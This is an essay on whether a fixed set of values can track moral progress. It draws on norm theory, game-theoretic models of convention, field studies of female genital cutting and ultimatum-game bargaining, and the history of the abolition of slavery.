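# Can a fixed set of values track moral progress when norms grow out of many different communities?

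## Norms, values, moral progress and what "fixed" can mean

Moral progress is change that is morally for the better. Enlightenment philosophers mostly took it for granted. In the twentieth century, in light of two world wars and the record of colonial conquest, many of their successors came to regard the idea as naive or worse. Philosophers have since returned to studying it seriously. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the recent literature, traces the revival to work by Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum in the 1980s and 1990s. It begins with examples from two hundred years ago, when the American economy thrived on slavery, millions of Chinese girls had bound feet, women could not vote, and people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely. Few readers would want to go back. Philosophers disagree about what makes such changes improvements, and whether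 anyone could have known beforehand that they would be.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill recommended "experiments in living", in which people try different ways of life so that they and others can learn from the results. Communities have run such experiments throughout history, mostly without meaning to. If people learned much of what they now believe about right and wrong in this way, a set of values written down at one moment might not have been enough for people to identify later improvements, because those who wrote it would have lacked the experience that taught the later lessons. But people can learn from a comparison only if they have some way of telling which result is better, and that seems to be a standard they had all along.

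### Norms, practices and values

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they believe that others follow it and expect them to follow it. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of conditional preferences. People prefer to conform if they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think people ought to conform (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is a shared habit rather than a social norm, because people do it whatever they expect of their neighbours. Pay requests do depend on expectations of others, since nobody would ask for a salary in proportion to education while expecting co-workers to base theirs on seniority.

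In Bicchieri's scheme, moral norms, unlike social norms, are not conditional on other people's compliance. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) observes that "nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few people would accept "all my fellow soldiers did it" from someone who had killed prisoners. Bicchieri allows that the line between social and moral norms may not be sharp. Rules about marriage or punishment often have features of both, since people can sincerely believe in them and still follow them only if their neighbours do.

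A practice is a regular way of doing things in a community, such as wage labour or arranged marriage. Several norms usually uphold a practice at once. Wage labour, for example, relies on rules about punctuality, who may give orders and what counts as fair pay. The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues in *What is a Social Practice?* (2018) that practices enable people to coordinate around things of value, and that a reformer can try to change either the shared meanings or the material conditions that keep a practice going.

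Values, such as liberty and loyalty, are the standards people use to judge practices and norms as better or worse. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from norms by how broadly they apply. A norm usually concerns a particular action or situation, whereas a value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends (an example from the European Social Survey's questionnaire documents, 2023).

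Smoking shows how a norm can change while a value stays the same. Lighting a cigarette in public without asking permission used to be ordinary and is now unacceptable in many places. The entry *Social Norms* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this among sudden changes in well-established behaviour. The underlying value, that one should not harm other people for one's own pleasure, need not have changed. People learned what smoke does to bystanders and then came to expect different conduct from one another. But they may also have come to give more weight to the bystander's health and less to the smoker's liberty, in which case a priority among values changed along with the norm. Larger moral changes can also be interpreted in either way.

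### What counts as progress

In *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), the philosopher Dale Jamieson works from what he calls the "naive conception", on which moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. The first condition suits people who judge by outcomes, and the second suits people who judge by duties. The definition doesn't include a standard for what makes a state of affairs better or an act right, so that standard has to come from somewhere else.

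The standard can be incomplete. Jamieson points out that a person who knows that A is better than B may call the move from B to A progress without knowing where C ranks. But not every improvement qualifies. If one slightly happy person joins a population whose existing members stay exactly as happy as before, Jamieson does not count the change as moral progress. He also doubts that a brief improvement in the world counts if it is a necessary step towards rapid decline. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, also require a causal link. In their view, an architect who makes random alterations and happens upon a better design has not made progress in designing the house.

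According to the entry *Progress* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the naive conception of moral progress works well if there is a single fixed principle of right action or a stable set of virtues. Few philosophers now think any one moral theory is enough. If the standard shifts, "better" may mean different things before and after the change.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Powell start instead with changes that most people would call progress and sort them into ten kinds. The table lists these kinds with examples from their discussion.

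| Kind of progress | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid moral norms | More people refrain from killing out of conviction, and apply the rule to strangers too |
| Better moral concepts | The concept of sexual harassment enables victims to name the wrong |
| Better understandings of the virtues | Honour comes to mean integrity and dignity, where for men it once meant readiness to avenge insults |
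| Better moral motivation | Sympathy extends beyond family and group to suffering beings generally |
| Better moral reasoning | Medical ethics gives weight to a patient's autonomy as well as to benefit and harm |
| Proper demoralization | People stop condemning interracial marriage or lending at interest |
| Proper moralization | People come to condemn duelling and footbinding |
| Better understandings of moral standing and status | People recognise that the interests of animals count |
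| Better understandings of morality itself | People expect reasons for a moral rule, where divine command or custom once sufficed |
| Better understandings of justice | People accept that they can owe justice to later generations |

Every row depends on an evaluative word such as "valid", "proper" or "better", so the typology organises judgments of progress without supplying the standard behind them. Sauer and colleagues report the objection that this approach, which starts from agreed examples, takes for granted the outlook of the people who agree on them. Buchanan and Powell treat their own list as provisional and reject accounts that fix the content of progress, because people have so often been wrong about morality.

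These kinds of moral progress also differ in how hard they are to reconcile with fixed values. Better compliance poses no difficulty, since people come to obey a norm that already exists. Demoralization is harder because it removes a rule that earlier people counted as part of morality. New concepts may be hardest of all, because a fixed list won't include a wrong that its writers had no way to describe.

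For some purposes, the cause of a change also matters. In 212 CE the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to free adult men throughout the empire. If, as some historians surmise, he wanted taxes and recruits, it is unclear whether this was moral progress or merely a welcome result. The same doubt applies to homicide rates in Europe, which fell roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries. Stronger states and growing markets may explain the early part of the decline without any change in moral attitudes. Buchanan and Powell reserve progress "in the robust sense" for changes that involve the use or improvement of people's moral capacities. They also allow a looser sense that covers gains from self-interest, but not a natural decline in parasites that happens to save lives. Other philosophers count any morally desirable change. All of these definitions still require a standard for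 telling better from worse.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

A fixed list is a set of specific norms and priorities that is never revised. Jamieson's "index" of moral progress comes close to one. It lists an end to war and slavery, less poverty and class privilege, wider liberty, more power for marginalised groups, and respect for animals and nature. He offers these as a minimum and concedes, as Musschenga and Meynen report, that the index is hard to defend against a charge of ethnocentrism. Nussbaum similarly lists ten capabilities that governments ought to secure, including bodily health, affiliation and play. Either would become a fixed list only if its supporters refused ever to amend it.

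A fixed principle is an abstract standard that can stay the same while its applications change. Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests is the usual example. The philosopher Ruth Macklin proposed two such principles. Her principle of humaneness, which comes from utilitarian theory, ranks societies by their sensitivity to human pain and suffering. Her principle of humanity, which comes from Kant's theory, ranks them by their recognition of human dignity and autonomy.

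Other philosophers hold constant only morality's function. For G. J. Warnock, writing in 1971, that function was to counteract people's "limited sympathies". For Philip Kitcher, it is to remedy "altruism failures", which occur when members of a group ignore one another's interests or desires. Katharina Sodoma explains the appeal of such views in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*. A change counts as progressive if it helps a system of norms do its job better, so nobody has to describe a final destination, and different ways of life can all improve without becoming alike. The weak point is the choice of function, since a change might serve one proposed function and set back another. David Wong proposes two, coordination between people and psychological order within each person, while David Velleman proposes meeting the need of people who live together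 to make sense to one another.

A fixed procedure is a method for revising values that stays the same while its results remain open. One example, from Kitcher's later work, is an ideal conversation that includes everyone a decision might affect, with all the participants well informed and sympathetic to one another. Following John Rawls's treatment of justice, *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) distinguishes a procedure that guarantees progress, a procedure that only makes it likely, and a "pure" procedure, whose results count as progress solely because the procedure produced them. The first two presuppose a separate standard for checking the results, so only a pure procedure can work without one.

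The recognition of sexual harassment as a wrong shows the differences. A list from 1900 would probably have omitted it. A defender of equal consideration could have recognized it by noticing that employers discounted women's interests at work. A follower of Kitcher's functional account could classify that recognition as the repair of an altruism failure. Under the ideal conversation, the result would depend on whether women raised the complaint and how the others responded.

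### What it takes to track progress

Tracking moral progress means reliably distinguishing moral improvements from other changes, including improvements that nobody has thought of yet. This requires both recognizing improvements and rejecting changes that aren't improvements, so a person who welcomed every change would not be tracking progress. It does not require moral facts that exist apart from human reasoning; Buchanan and Powell speak of "reliable" judgments about progress without assuming such facts. They want a conception of moral progress to guide judgments about whether it "has occurred, is occurring, or is likely to occur in the future". These are three separate tasks, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

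Ranking past changes is the easiest test for a fixed set of values, and passing it proves the least, because anyone can write a standard that approves of the changes that led to it. *Whither Moral Progress?* points out that if people measure the past only by its distance from their present views, even a random walk will look like steady progress.

A fairer test is whether people can use their standard to recognise a new improvement. They have to judge a proposal or an unfamiliar practice while the argument over it continues, and they may need terms that the standard does not contain.

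Identifying improvements in advance is harder still. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's view suggests that this is sometimes possible and sometimes not. He thinks some reasons, such as those against slavery and the suppression of homosexuality, were available long before most people acted on them. But he thinks people living under feudalism could not have grasped the reasons for freedom of religion and expression, however well they reasoned, because those reasons depend on a modern understanding of political legitimacy and of the individual's independence from the state. If Nagel is right, people could not have identified some improvements until institutions had changed.

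Four meanings of "fixed" and three tasks make twelve pairings, and an answer for one need not hold for another. People with a fixed list of values that includes liberty and the relief of poverty could rank many past changes correctly and still fail to recognize a wrong they have no word for. A principle such as equal consideration logically covers new cases, but people may profess it for generations without noticing what it implies, so its use for looking ahead depends on their skill in applying it. With a fixed function, the best evidence tends to come late, after a community has lived with a practice and can see whether it eased the conflicts it was meant to ease. A fixed procedure best suits the middle task, testing a proposal once somebody makes it. Because its users leave the results open, they mostly can't claim to name the next improvement in advance.

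### Four views of what morality is

Moral realists hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or what a society accepts. If they are right, an unchanging standard exists, but people may not have written it down correctly yet.

Constructivists hold that the valid moral norms are the ones a suitable reasoning procedure would produce. People's actual reasoning falls short of that procedure, so any current list of the norms it would produce is an estimate.

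Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a culture's or a person's values. Some conclude that talk of moral progress makes no sense without a frame of reference common to all cultures. Wong and Velleman are also relativists, but Sodoma shows that on their accounts a community can still improve, because its norms can serve their function more or less well.

Pragmatists about moral progress, such as Kitcher, hold that it consists in solving problems of living together, not approaching a truth given in advance. Kitcher calls this "progress from" rather than "progress to". This view is much easier to reconcile with a fixed function or procedure than with a fixed list of values.

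## How a community comes to have a norm

Many norms begin with a recurring problem that nobody can solve alone. In David Hume's example, two people in a rowing boat get nowhere unless they pull together, and they fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. The philosopher David Lewis developed Hume's idea in *Convention* (1969) using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Lewis's account is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026).

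### How one solution wins

Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people can fit their actions together in several ways and everyone does better if they manage it. For example, two friends want to eat together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Drivers face the same kind of problem when choosing a side of the road, as do traders when choosing a currency. Inmates in prisoner-of-war camps have settled on cigarettes as money without anyone directing the choice.

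The entry *Convention* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Lewis's definition. A regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it in the recurring situation, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the combinations of actions. Everyone also prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do, and would have the same preference about some alternative regularity if people were following that one. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Conventions are to some degree arbitrary because an alternative would have served.

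Nothing in the logic of the restaurant problem favours one restaurant over another. Lewis thought people first reach a solution by chance, by agreement or because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York without arranging it, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. After a few successes, precedent makes the same choice stand out even more.

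Brian Skyrms gives chance a larger role. In his models, successful strategies spread through a population, and which convention wins depends only on how people happened to behave at the start. Robert Sugden doubts that such models can do without Lewis's idea that some options stand out, because people who learn from precedent must already agree on which pattern to continue. If the friends have met at Luigi's on three rainy Fridays, the precedent could be "Luigi's" or "Luigi's when it rains". On either view, a community can end up with a particular rule by accident.

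### From convention to social norm

Conventions such as driving on one side of the road need little enforcement, because a driver who breaks them risks a crash. In other situations, each person's interest conflicts with everyone else's. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished norms that solve coordination problems from norms that keep people from exploiting one another's cooperation. She also described "norms of partiality", which stabilise an unequal arrangement in favour of those who already benefit from it.

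Sugden illustrates exploitation with two academics who swap houses for a sabbatical. Each would rather not clean, whatever the other does, yet both prefer two clean houses to two dirty ones. If they swap only once, neither has a selfish reason to clean. But if they swap every summer, each can clean as long as the other does and retaliate for a while after a lapse, and this arrangement can sustain itself.

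In a larger group, gossip, ridicule and ostracism can take the place of retaliation. Bicchieri shows that once people expect such sanctions for breaking a norm of cooperation, taking advantage of a cooperative partner is no longer the best choice. There are then two stable outcomes, one in which everyone follows the norm and one in which nobody does.

In Bicchieri's terms, a convention needs only empirical expectations, whereas a social norm also needs normative ones. Lewis thought empirical expectations would tend to produce normative ones, because when people rely on a convention, each can see that the others expect and want conformity, and they are likely to reproach or distrust anyone who deviates. Margaret Gilbert objects that this is only a tendency, since rational people could keep up a convention without thinking anyone ought to follow it.

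Bicchieri and Mercier (2014) explain in *Norms and Beliefs* that the distinction affects whether a law changes behaviour. A government can move traffic to the other side of the road by decree, because every driver wants to match the others and trusts them to obey. Bans on female genital cutting have rarely worked, because each family still fears its neighbours' judgment. Laws work better when they are fairly close to existing norms. In Ghana, a moderate law protecting the inheritance of women and children was more effective than an earlier, more extreme one.

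Adults then teach the norm to children, who never faced the original choice. The sociologist Talcott Parsons believed that upbringing turns a society's norms into lasting dispositions. Bicchieri replies that if this were so, norms would change slowly and people's convictions would predict their conduct. But sexual mores have changed quickly, and studies often find that even a belief in honesty acquired in childhood does not predict honest behaviour. What people think their group believes predicts their behaviour better. Bicchieri proposes instead that people learn norms from typical cases, such as accepting gifts but not bribes, and then apply them as default rules until the drawbacks become obvious.

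*Why Moral Progress is Annoying* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) describes a "norm psychology" that makes familiar rules feel effortless and violations of them irritating. It adapts people to whatever norms surround them, just or unjust. If that is right, a person's comfort or discomfort with a norm is not evidence for or against it.

### Why a worse norm can last

Suppose a community could follow either of two norms, A or B, when its members deal with one another in pairs. Two people who both follow A get 3 each, two who both follow B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets 0. People meet at random, and a share *p* of them follows A. Someone who follows A can then expect 3*p*, and someone who follows B can expect 2(1 − *p*). Switching from B to A pays only if

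3*p* > 2(1 − *p*), so 5*p* > 2, so *p* > 0.4.

| Share following A | Expected payoff from A | Expected payoff from B | Community average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If everyone follows B, a lone reformer who switches to A drops from 2 to 0. Everyone could agree that A is better and still have good reason to stay with B. If every starting split between A and B were equally likely, and people gradually switched to whichever norm left them better off, the community would end up with B two times in five.

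As A spreads, the average in the last column falls from 2 to 1.2, and it doesn't get back to 2 until 80 per cent have switched. An observer looking for progress halfway through would conclude that the reform had made things worse.

Experiments confirm that conventions can tip, though not always at the threshold given by simple arithmetic. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, who met in changing pairs and earned money for giving the same name to a pictured face. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who used a different one. The confederates failed when they made up less than about a quarter of the group, and above that they won over most of the others. Neither name paid better, so the calculation above would have put the threshold at one half. But the confederates never switched, and the other players went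 by their recent encounters, so a few meetings in a row with confederates could convert someone, who then helped convert others.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied norms that had become harmful. In their laboratory societies, people's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, while anyone who deviated from it paid a penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a society would abandon the norm. Harmful norms often persisted even when participants chose the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most societies did abandon the norm when the experimenters helped them reach a common understanding of what they would gain by changing.

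### Norms that most people privately reject

Members of the imaginary community know what the others want, but real people often have to guess from behaviour. A group can therefore keep up a norm that most of its members dislike, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Someone who privately objects to a norm sees everyone else complying. She stays silent because she fears ridicule or ostracism, but she assumes the others comply because they approve. So she complies too, which gives the others more evidence that everyone approves. Bicchieri and Mercier cite studies that found this pattern among prison guards, gang members and schoolteachers, many of whom thought their group's rules were too strict or wrong.

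Revealing the truth may not be enough to end such a norm. According to Bicchieri, people must first believe the report about what others think, and then believe that the others will act on it. Otherwise the first family to change still risks being the only one.

### Genital cutting in Sudan and its neighbours

Female genital cutting has no documented health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and death. Bicchieri found that campaigns about its health risks and moral arguments about bodily autonomy and gender equality did not end the practice in Sudan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her findings, families were responding to shared expectations about chastity, beauty and parental love, and reasoning that redefined those expectations was more effective.

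Language was part of the difficulty, because the only traditional word for an uncut girl, *ghalfa*, roughly meant "prostitute". A campaign that began in 2008 offered a replacement, *saleema*, meaning whole or unharmed. An evaluation based on data from 2015 to 2017, summarised by The Communication Initiative, found that the campaign weakened social norms in favour of cutting. The evaluators measured norms but not whether families cut fewer girls.

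Many aid programmes rest on a more specific theory, in which the need to marry keeps families cutting, much as the imaginary community is trapped in norm B. (Scholars have explained footbinding in China in the same way.) Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) spelled out the theory in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* in order to test it. Suppose a successful marriage is worth *b* to a family, cutting does harm equal to *c*, and marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share *q* of families cut, a cutting family can expect *qb* − *c* and a non-cutting family (1 − *q*)*b*. A family therefore does better by cutting only if *q* is above (*b* + *c*)/2*b*. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, the threshold is 60 per cent, so a programme that persuaded just over 40 per cent of families to stop together could expect the rest to follow.

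If the theory were right, nearly all the families in a community would cut their daughters or nearly none would. Efferson and colleagues checked this with about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the team photographed the girls' feet to look for henna. Families there apply it to a girl's feet when they have her cut, and almost never at any other time in her early childhood. Doctors also asked each girl whether and when she had been "purified", the local term for being cut.

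One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. Rates in the others were spread across the range with no gap between high and low, and families who practised cutting often lived next door to families who didn't. A separate test of 2,260 adults' unspoken attitudes found a single broad cluster, where two opposed norms should have produced two clusters. Some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage over cutting, so marriage prospects matter to some people. But whole communities in Gezira were not stuck in the worse equilibrium of a simple coordination game.

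This result counts against the marriage trap more than against Bicchieri's general account. She allows that people differ in how many others must follow a norm before they will, and families also differ in how much they value the practice itself. With enough variety of both kinds, a community can remain mixed. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in a survey of research on changing norms in developing countries, treats behaviour as the combined result of people's own values, material payoffs and social influences. There is no reason to expect the relative weight of these three to be the same everywhere.

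Later experiments elsewhere in the region suggest that it isn't. In Somalia, where 98 per cent of women have undergone cutting, *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* reports that people overestimated their neighbours' support for infibulation, the most severe form. Correcting the mistake reduced the likelihood of infibulation by 39 per cent two years later. For *Does it matter what others think*, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues studied more than 3,000 parents in Ethiopia. Many wanted the practice to stop but still planned to have a daughter cut. The parents too overestimated local support, but telling them about opposition in a nearby community had no detectable effect on what they thought others believed.

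Even a successful campaign may lead only to a less harmful norm. Many Somali families are moving from infibulation to a milder form of cutting. Young, in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, asks whether a milder form like this leads to abandonment or becomes the new norm. Such a change can be an improvement and still delay a larger one.

### Sharing in fifteen societies

Communities that face the same problem can settle on very different rules, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues found when they ran a bargaining experiment in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one person receives a sum of money and offers part of it to an anonymous member of the same community. The second person can accept the offer or refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. If both were purely selfish, the second person would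 accept any offer, so the first would offer as little as possible.

People did not consistently behave this way in any of the fifteen societies, but they departed from it in different ways. In results published in 2001 and 2005, average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to nearly three-fifths in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Machiguenga households produce most of what they need themselves, while Lamalera's whalers hunt in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people offered more than half and others rejected those offers, which makes sense in societies where accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt.

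Offers tended to be higher in societies with more market exchange and in those whose members gained more from cooperating outside the family. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently explain the results. In a second round, published in 2010, Henrich's team measured market exchange by the share of their calories that people bought, and again found fairer offers where that share was higher.

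These correlations do not establish that markets make people fairer, since communities with habits of fair dealing may also find it easier to trade. Researchers also sampled only one or a few settlements in most of the fifteen societies. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) compared 16 villages of a single Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, using a different game, in which players contribute to a common pot. The villages differed from one another about as much as separate cultures had in earlier studies, and their size and make-up helped explain the differences. Some of what looks like a society's norm may therefore be a response to local circumstances.

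### Rules whose purpose nobody knows

People often can't tell which of their rules help them, so they can't simply keep those and drop the rest. Anthropologists call this causal opacity. Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Women in the Colombian Amazon spend several days scraping, grating, washing and boiling it and letting it stand. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps might not see signs of the slow poisoning for years.

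Practices can improve without anyone understanding them. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) had people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, then pass their last settings on to the next person. Over five "generations" of participants, the wheels became faster, but participants' understanding of the physics did not improve.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that the same must be true of the norms that govern cooperation. Because people punish breaches of important and "silly" rules alike, someone who grows up with both has trouble telling them apart. Even a silly rule may be useful. In computer simulations by Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022), artificial agents got better at enforcing a taboo on a poisonous berry when there was also a taboo on a harmless one, because they had more practice at enforcement.

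When people can't tell what a norm does, conservatives and reformers each have an argument. A rule that looks pointless may be preventing a harm that nobody remembers, which is a reason to change it carefully and watch what happens. But a defender who can't say what a rule does can't be confident that it does any good, and its age is only weak evidence that it does. Bicchieri points out that even a norm that now has a useful function need not have arisen because of it.

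A norm's existence is therefore weak evidence that it is good. It is some evidence because norms that visibly benefit their followers are easier to keep up, and in the two-norm example the community settles on the better norm from more starting points. But the payoffs in that example belong only to the people who choose whether to follow the norm. Honour killing may persist because each family fears its neighbours' contempt, and the woman who is killed has no say. A norm can also suit all its followers because the harm falls on someone else.

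Communities with different norms don't always have different values. Bicchieri observes that a society can sustain trust through several strategies at once, with punishments for cheats that range from mild to harsh. One fishing village might take turns at the best spot and another might draw lots, both for the sake of fairness. A judge whose fixed list required taking turns would wrongly fault the second village. If the list required only fairness, the judge would still have to find out how each rule worked for the people living under it.

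## Communities as experiments in slavery and free labour

Somebody has to try a rule to find out how it works for the people living under it. Mill argued for experiments in living because people are fallible, and he added that the experimenters must not injure others. His typical experimenter is therefore a volunteer, perhaps an eccentric, who suffers most of the harm if things go badly.

The American philosopher John Dewey applied the idea to moral principles. He held that people should start with the principles they have, see what follows from living by them, and revise them if the consequences are unsatisfactory. Elizabeth Anderson, who works in Dewey's tradition, defends this approach in the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. When people consult their intuitions about a moral case, she argues, they imagine acting in a certain way and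 how they would respond to the result. But people often regret even careful decisions. If real deliberation is that fallible, imagined deliberation about situations nobody will ever face is even less trustworthy.

A practice can test a moral principle only if people predict what will happen under it, a community lives by it, others can see the result, and somebody is entitled to say how it went. Deciding who is entitled to say is the hardest part, because employers and workers can watch the same events under a system of labour and report opposite results, whereas the builders and users of a collapsed bridge agree that it failed.

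People who see the result up close may not learn from it, either. Before John Newton wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", he captained slave ships and tortured and killed people aboard them. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade at the time. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

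### Trials in small bands

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, extends Mill's phrase to the whole prehistory of ethics. In his reconstruction, early humans lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, in mixed groups of limited size. They had some psychological altruism, meaning that they adjusted their wishes to those they perceived in others. They could not have lived together without it, but it often failed, particularly when the other individual belonged to a different clique or a tempting reward was near, and they spent a great deal of time making peace.

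Kitcher thinks the way out began with self-command. People learned to think "Don't do that!" when they were about to do something that usually caused trouble. Their first motive was fear of how others would react. Later, bands also drew on pride, solidarity, and awe of unseen ancestors and gods, and the bands that combined several motives got better compliance. The earliest rules probably told people to share and forbade violence. Different bands tried different rules, and some rules spread more than others. Kitcher estimates that people developed ethics this way, in small groups, for about four-fifths of its history. By 5,000 years ago, some people lived in much larger societies and were writing rules down.

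Trade illustrates how such trials could have extended protection to outsiders. Archaeologists have found Paleolithic tools far from the nearest source of their raw materials, so some bands probably exchanged goods. A band that wanted to trade with its neighbours would have had to stop attacking them, at least for a while. If the bands that traded peacefully thrived, the idea of rules that protect strangers could have spread with their success.

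Kitcher calls this a "how possibly" explanation. The evidence is too thin to establish what actually happened, and he wants only to show that ethics could have developed without divine revelation or a special perception of values. His story answers people who think ethics must have had such a source, but it does not show that early communities learned from their trials.

Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, object that ethics had several sources, most of them older than the one Kitcher describes. Kitcher dates the beginning of ethics to the acquisition of full language, at least 50,000 years ago. Braddock and Rosenberg argue that people could not have developed language unless they already followed norms, including one of telling the truth when lying was tempting. Toolmaking also needed norms. Anyone who spent time improving a hand axe or teaching others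 to make one had less time to find food, so the group had to share food with its inventors and teachers or risk losing the technique. Shared childcare may have come first, because it freed mothers to forage and gave adults time to teach.

This alternative is also speculative. But if it is even partly right, early communities were testing norms against several problems at once, and a norm that preserved toolmaking skills may have done little to remedy failures of altruism. That would make it harder to identify one fixed function of morality from its origins. In both accounts, success also means survival and spread, and a band might have succeeded in this sense by making its captives do the heaviest work.

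### An ordinary institution

Slavery passed the test of survival for thousands of years. Szostak's *Unique historical transformation* points out that before the nineteenth century, the vast majority of human societies kept some of their people in slavery or serfdom. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives examples from classical Greece and Rome, the trans-Saharan trade, and the Vikings' raids around the North Sea. In the Americas, owners used slaves mainly to produce goods for sale. Elsewhere, rulers relied on slaves as loyal servants, and men kept them for sex. In all these systems, one person possessed another and used them as though they had no will of their own.

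People had doubts about slavery long before anyone organised against it. A tradition in Roman and medieval law held that slavery violated natural law and existed only by human convention. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But apart from the resistance of enslaved people, Brown finds no movement that opposed slavery everywhere until the eighteenth century. Earlier critics attacked particular practices or the enslavement of particular peoples.

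This record fits Nagel's view that the reasons against slavery were available long before most people acted on them. It is hard to reconcile with the view that humanity had to discover by experiment that slavery was wrong. Brown sees a wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He compares slavery with eating meat, which he thinks many people know is cruel but keep doing because everyone does it.

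### The Quakers and a bill of sale

The first group to act together against slavery was the Quakers, a Protestant sect that began as slaveholders. Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that they had no theological orthodoxy for leaders to enforce, so dissenters had unusual freedom. Quakers also distrusted wealth and condemned violence, and slavery produced enormous wealth through constant violence. Once purists began to argue that a Quaker could not own slaves, giving up slaves became a test of membership.

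In this respect Quaker communities came close to running an experiment of Mill's kind, since they gave up slaves at their own expense and in view of their neighbours. According to Brown, they first did so to reinforce their identity as Quakers. They took the cause to the wider world later, because of the politics surrounding the American Revolution.

John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial New Jersey, was among the pioneers in opposing slavery. Kitcher tells his story from Woolman's journal. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman felt uneasy, wrote it anyway, and was unhappy with himself afterwards. Over the following months he reflected, talked with other Quakers and argued with people who defended slavery. He became determined to oppose it and spent years travelling, preaching and writing against it.

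Kitcher contrasts Woolman with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. Thousands of Woolman's contemporaries did the same sorts of things as Woolman every day, and Kitcher sees no plausible way he could have detected a moral fact that they missed. Woolman's journal is mostly an argument about Christian duty, with no graphic descriptions of cruelty and no full portrait of any enslaved person. Kitcher concludes that Woolman reopened a conversation about how people should live together rather than making a discovery. He thinks moral progress comes from such conversations.

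A moral realist can reply that people also make discoveries by thinking, as mathematicians do, without observing a physical signal. And Woolman's change of mind is no easier to explain as learning from an experiment. He reasoned from a conception of duty he already held, not from a comparison of the results of slave and free labour. Defenders of slavery drew the opposite conclusion from the same scriptures, and both sides quoted the Golden Rule.

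### Petitions, failed predictions and escapes

In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. The following year 11,000 people in Manchester, about a fifth of the town, signed a petition against it. Anderson says in an interview by Simon Cushing (2014) that the campaigners "essentially invented the social movement". They set up local chapters, collected documentary evidence, designed slogans and images, and told members how their representatives had voted. Supporters also boycotted sugar. By 1833, when Parliament voted to end slavery in the colonies, it had received at least 12,124 petitions. An estimated one in five British men over 15 signed one that year.

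Many people can sign a petition and still be wrong. Anderson accepts that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive, and she looks for features that make some more likely to lead to moral learning, such as challenging the biases of the powerful. A petition also records only the opinions of people who are free to sign it.

The campaign did produce some results that resemble an experiment's. Many abolitionists expected slavery to decline gradually once Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, but Brown recounts that it didn't. They then pressed for kinder treatment of enslaved people, but Caribbean slaveholders wouldn't meaningfully cooperate. The campaigners demanded emancipation only after that, first gradual and finally immediate. They had changed their plans after their predictions failed in public, much as Dewey would have recommended. They revised their view of how to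 end slavery, which most of them had condemned from the start.

Enslaved people's actions provided a different kind of evidence, which contradicted a factual claim made by slaveholders in the American South. Slaveholders said that their slaves lived better than northern wage workers because a master would not turn them out when a recession lowered the price of cotton. But as Anderson told the Prindle Institute, a continuous stream of enslaved people escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Enslaved people who stayed resisted in other ways, by breaking tools or walking off the plantation without a pass.

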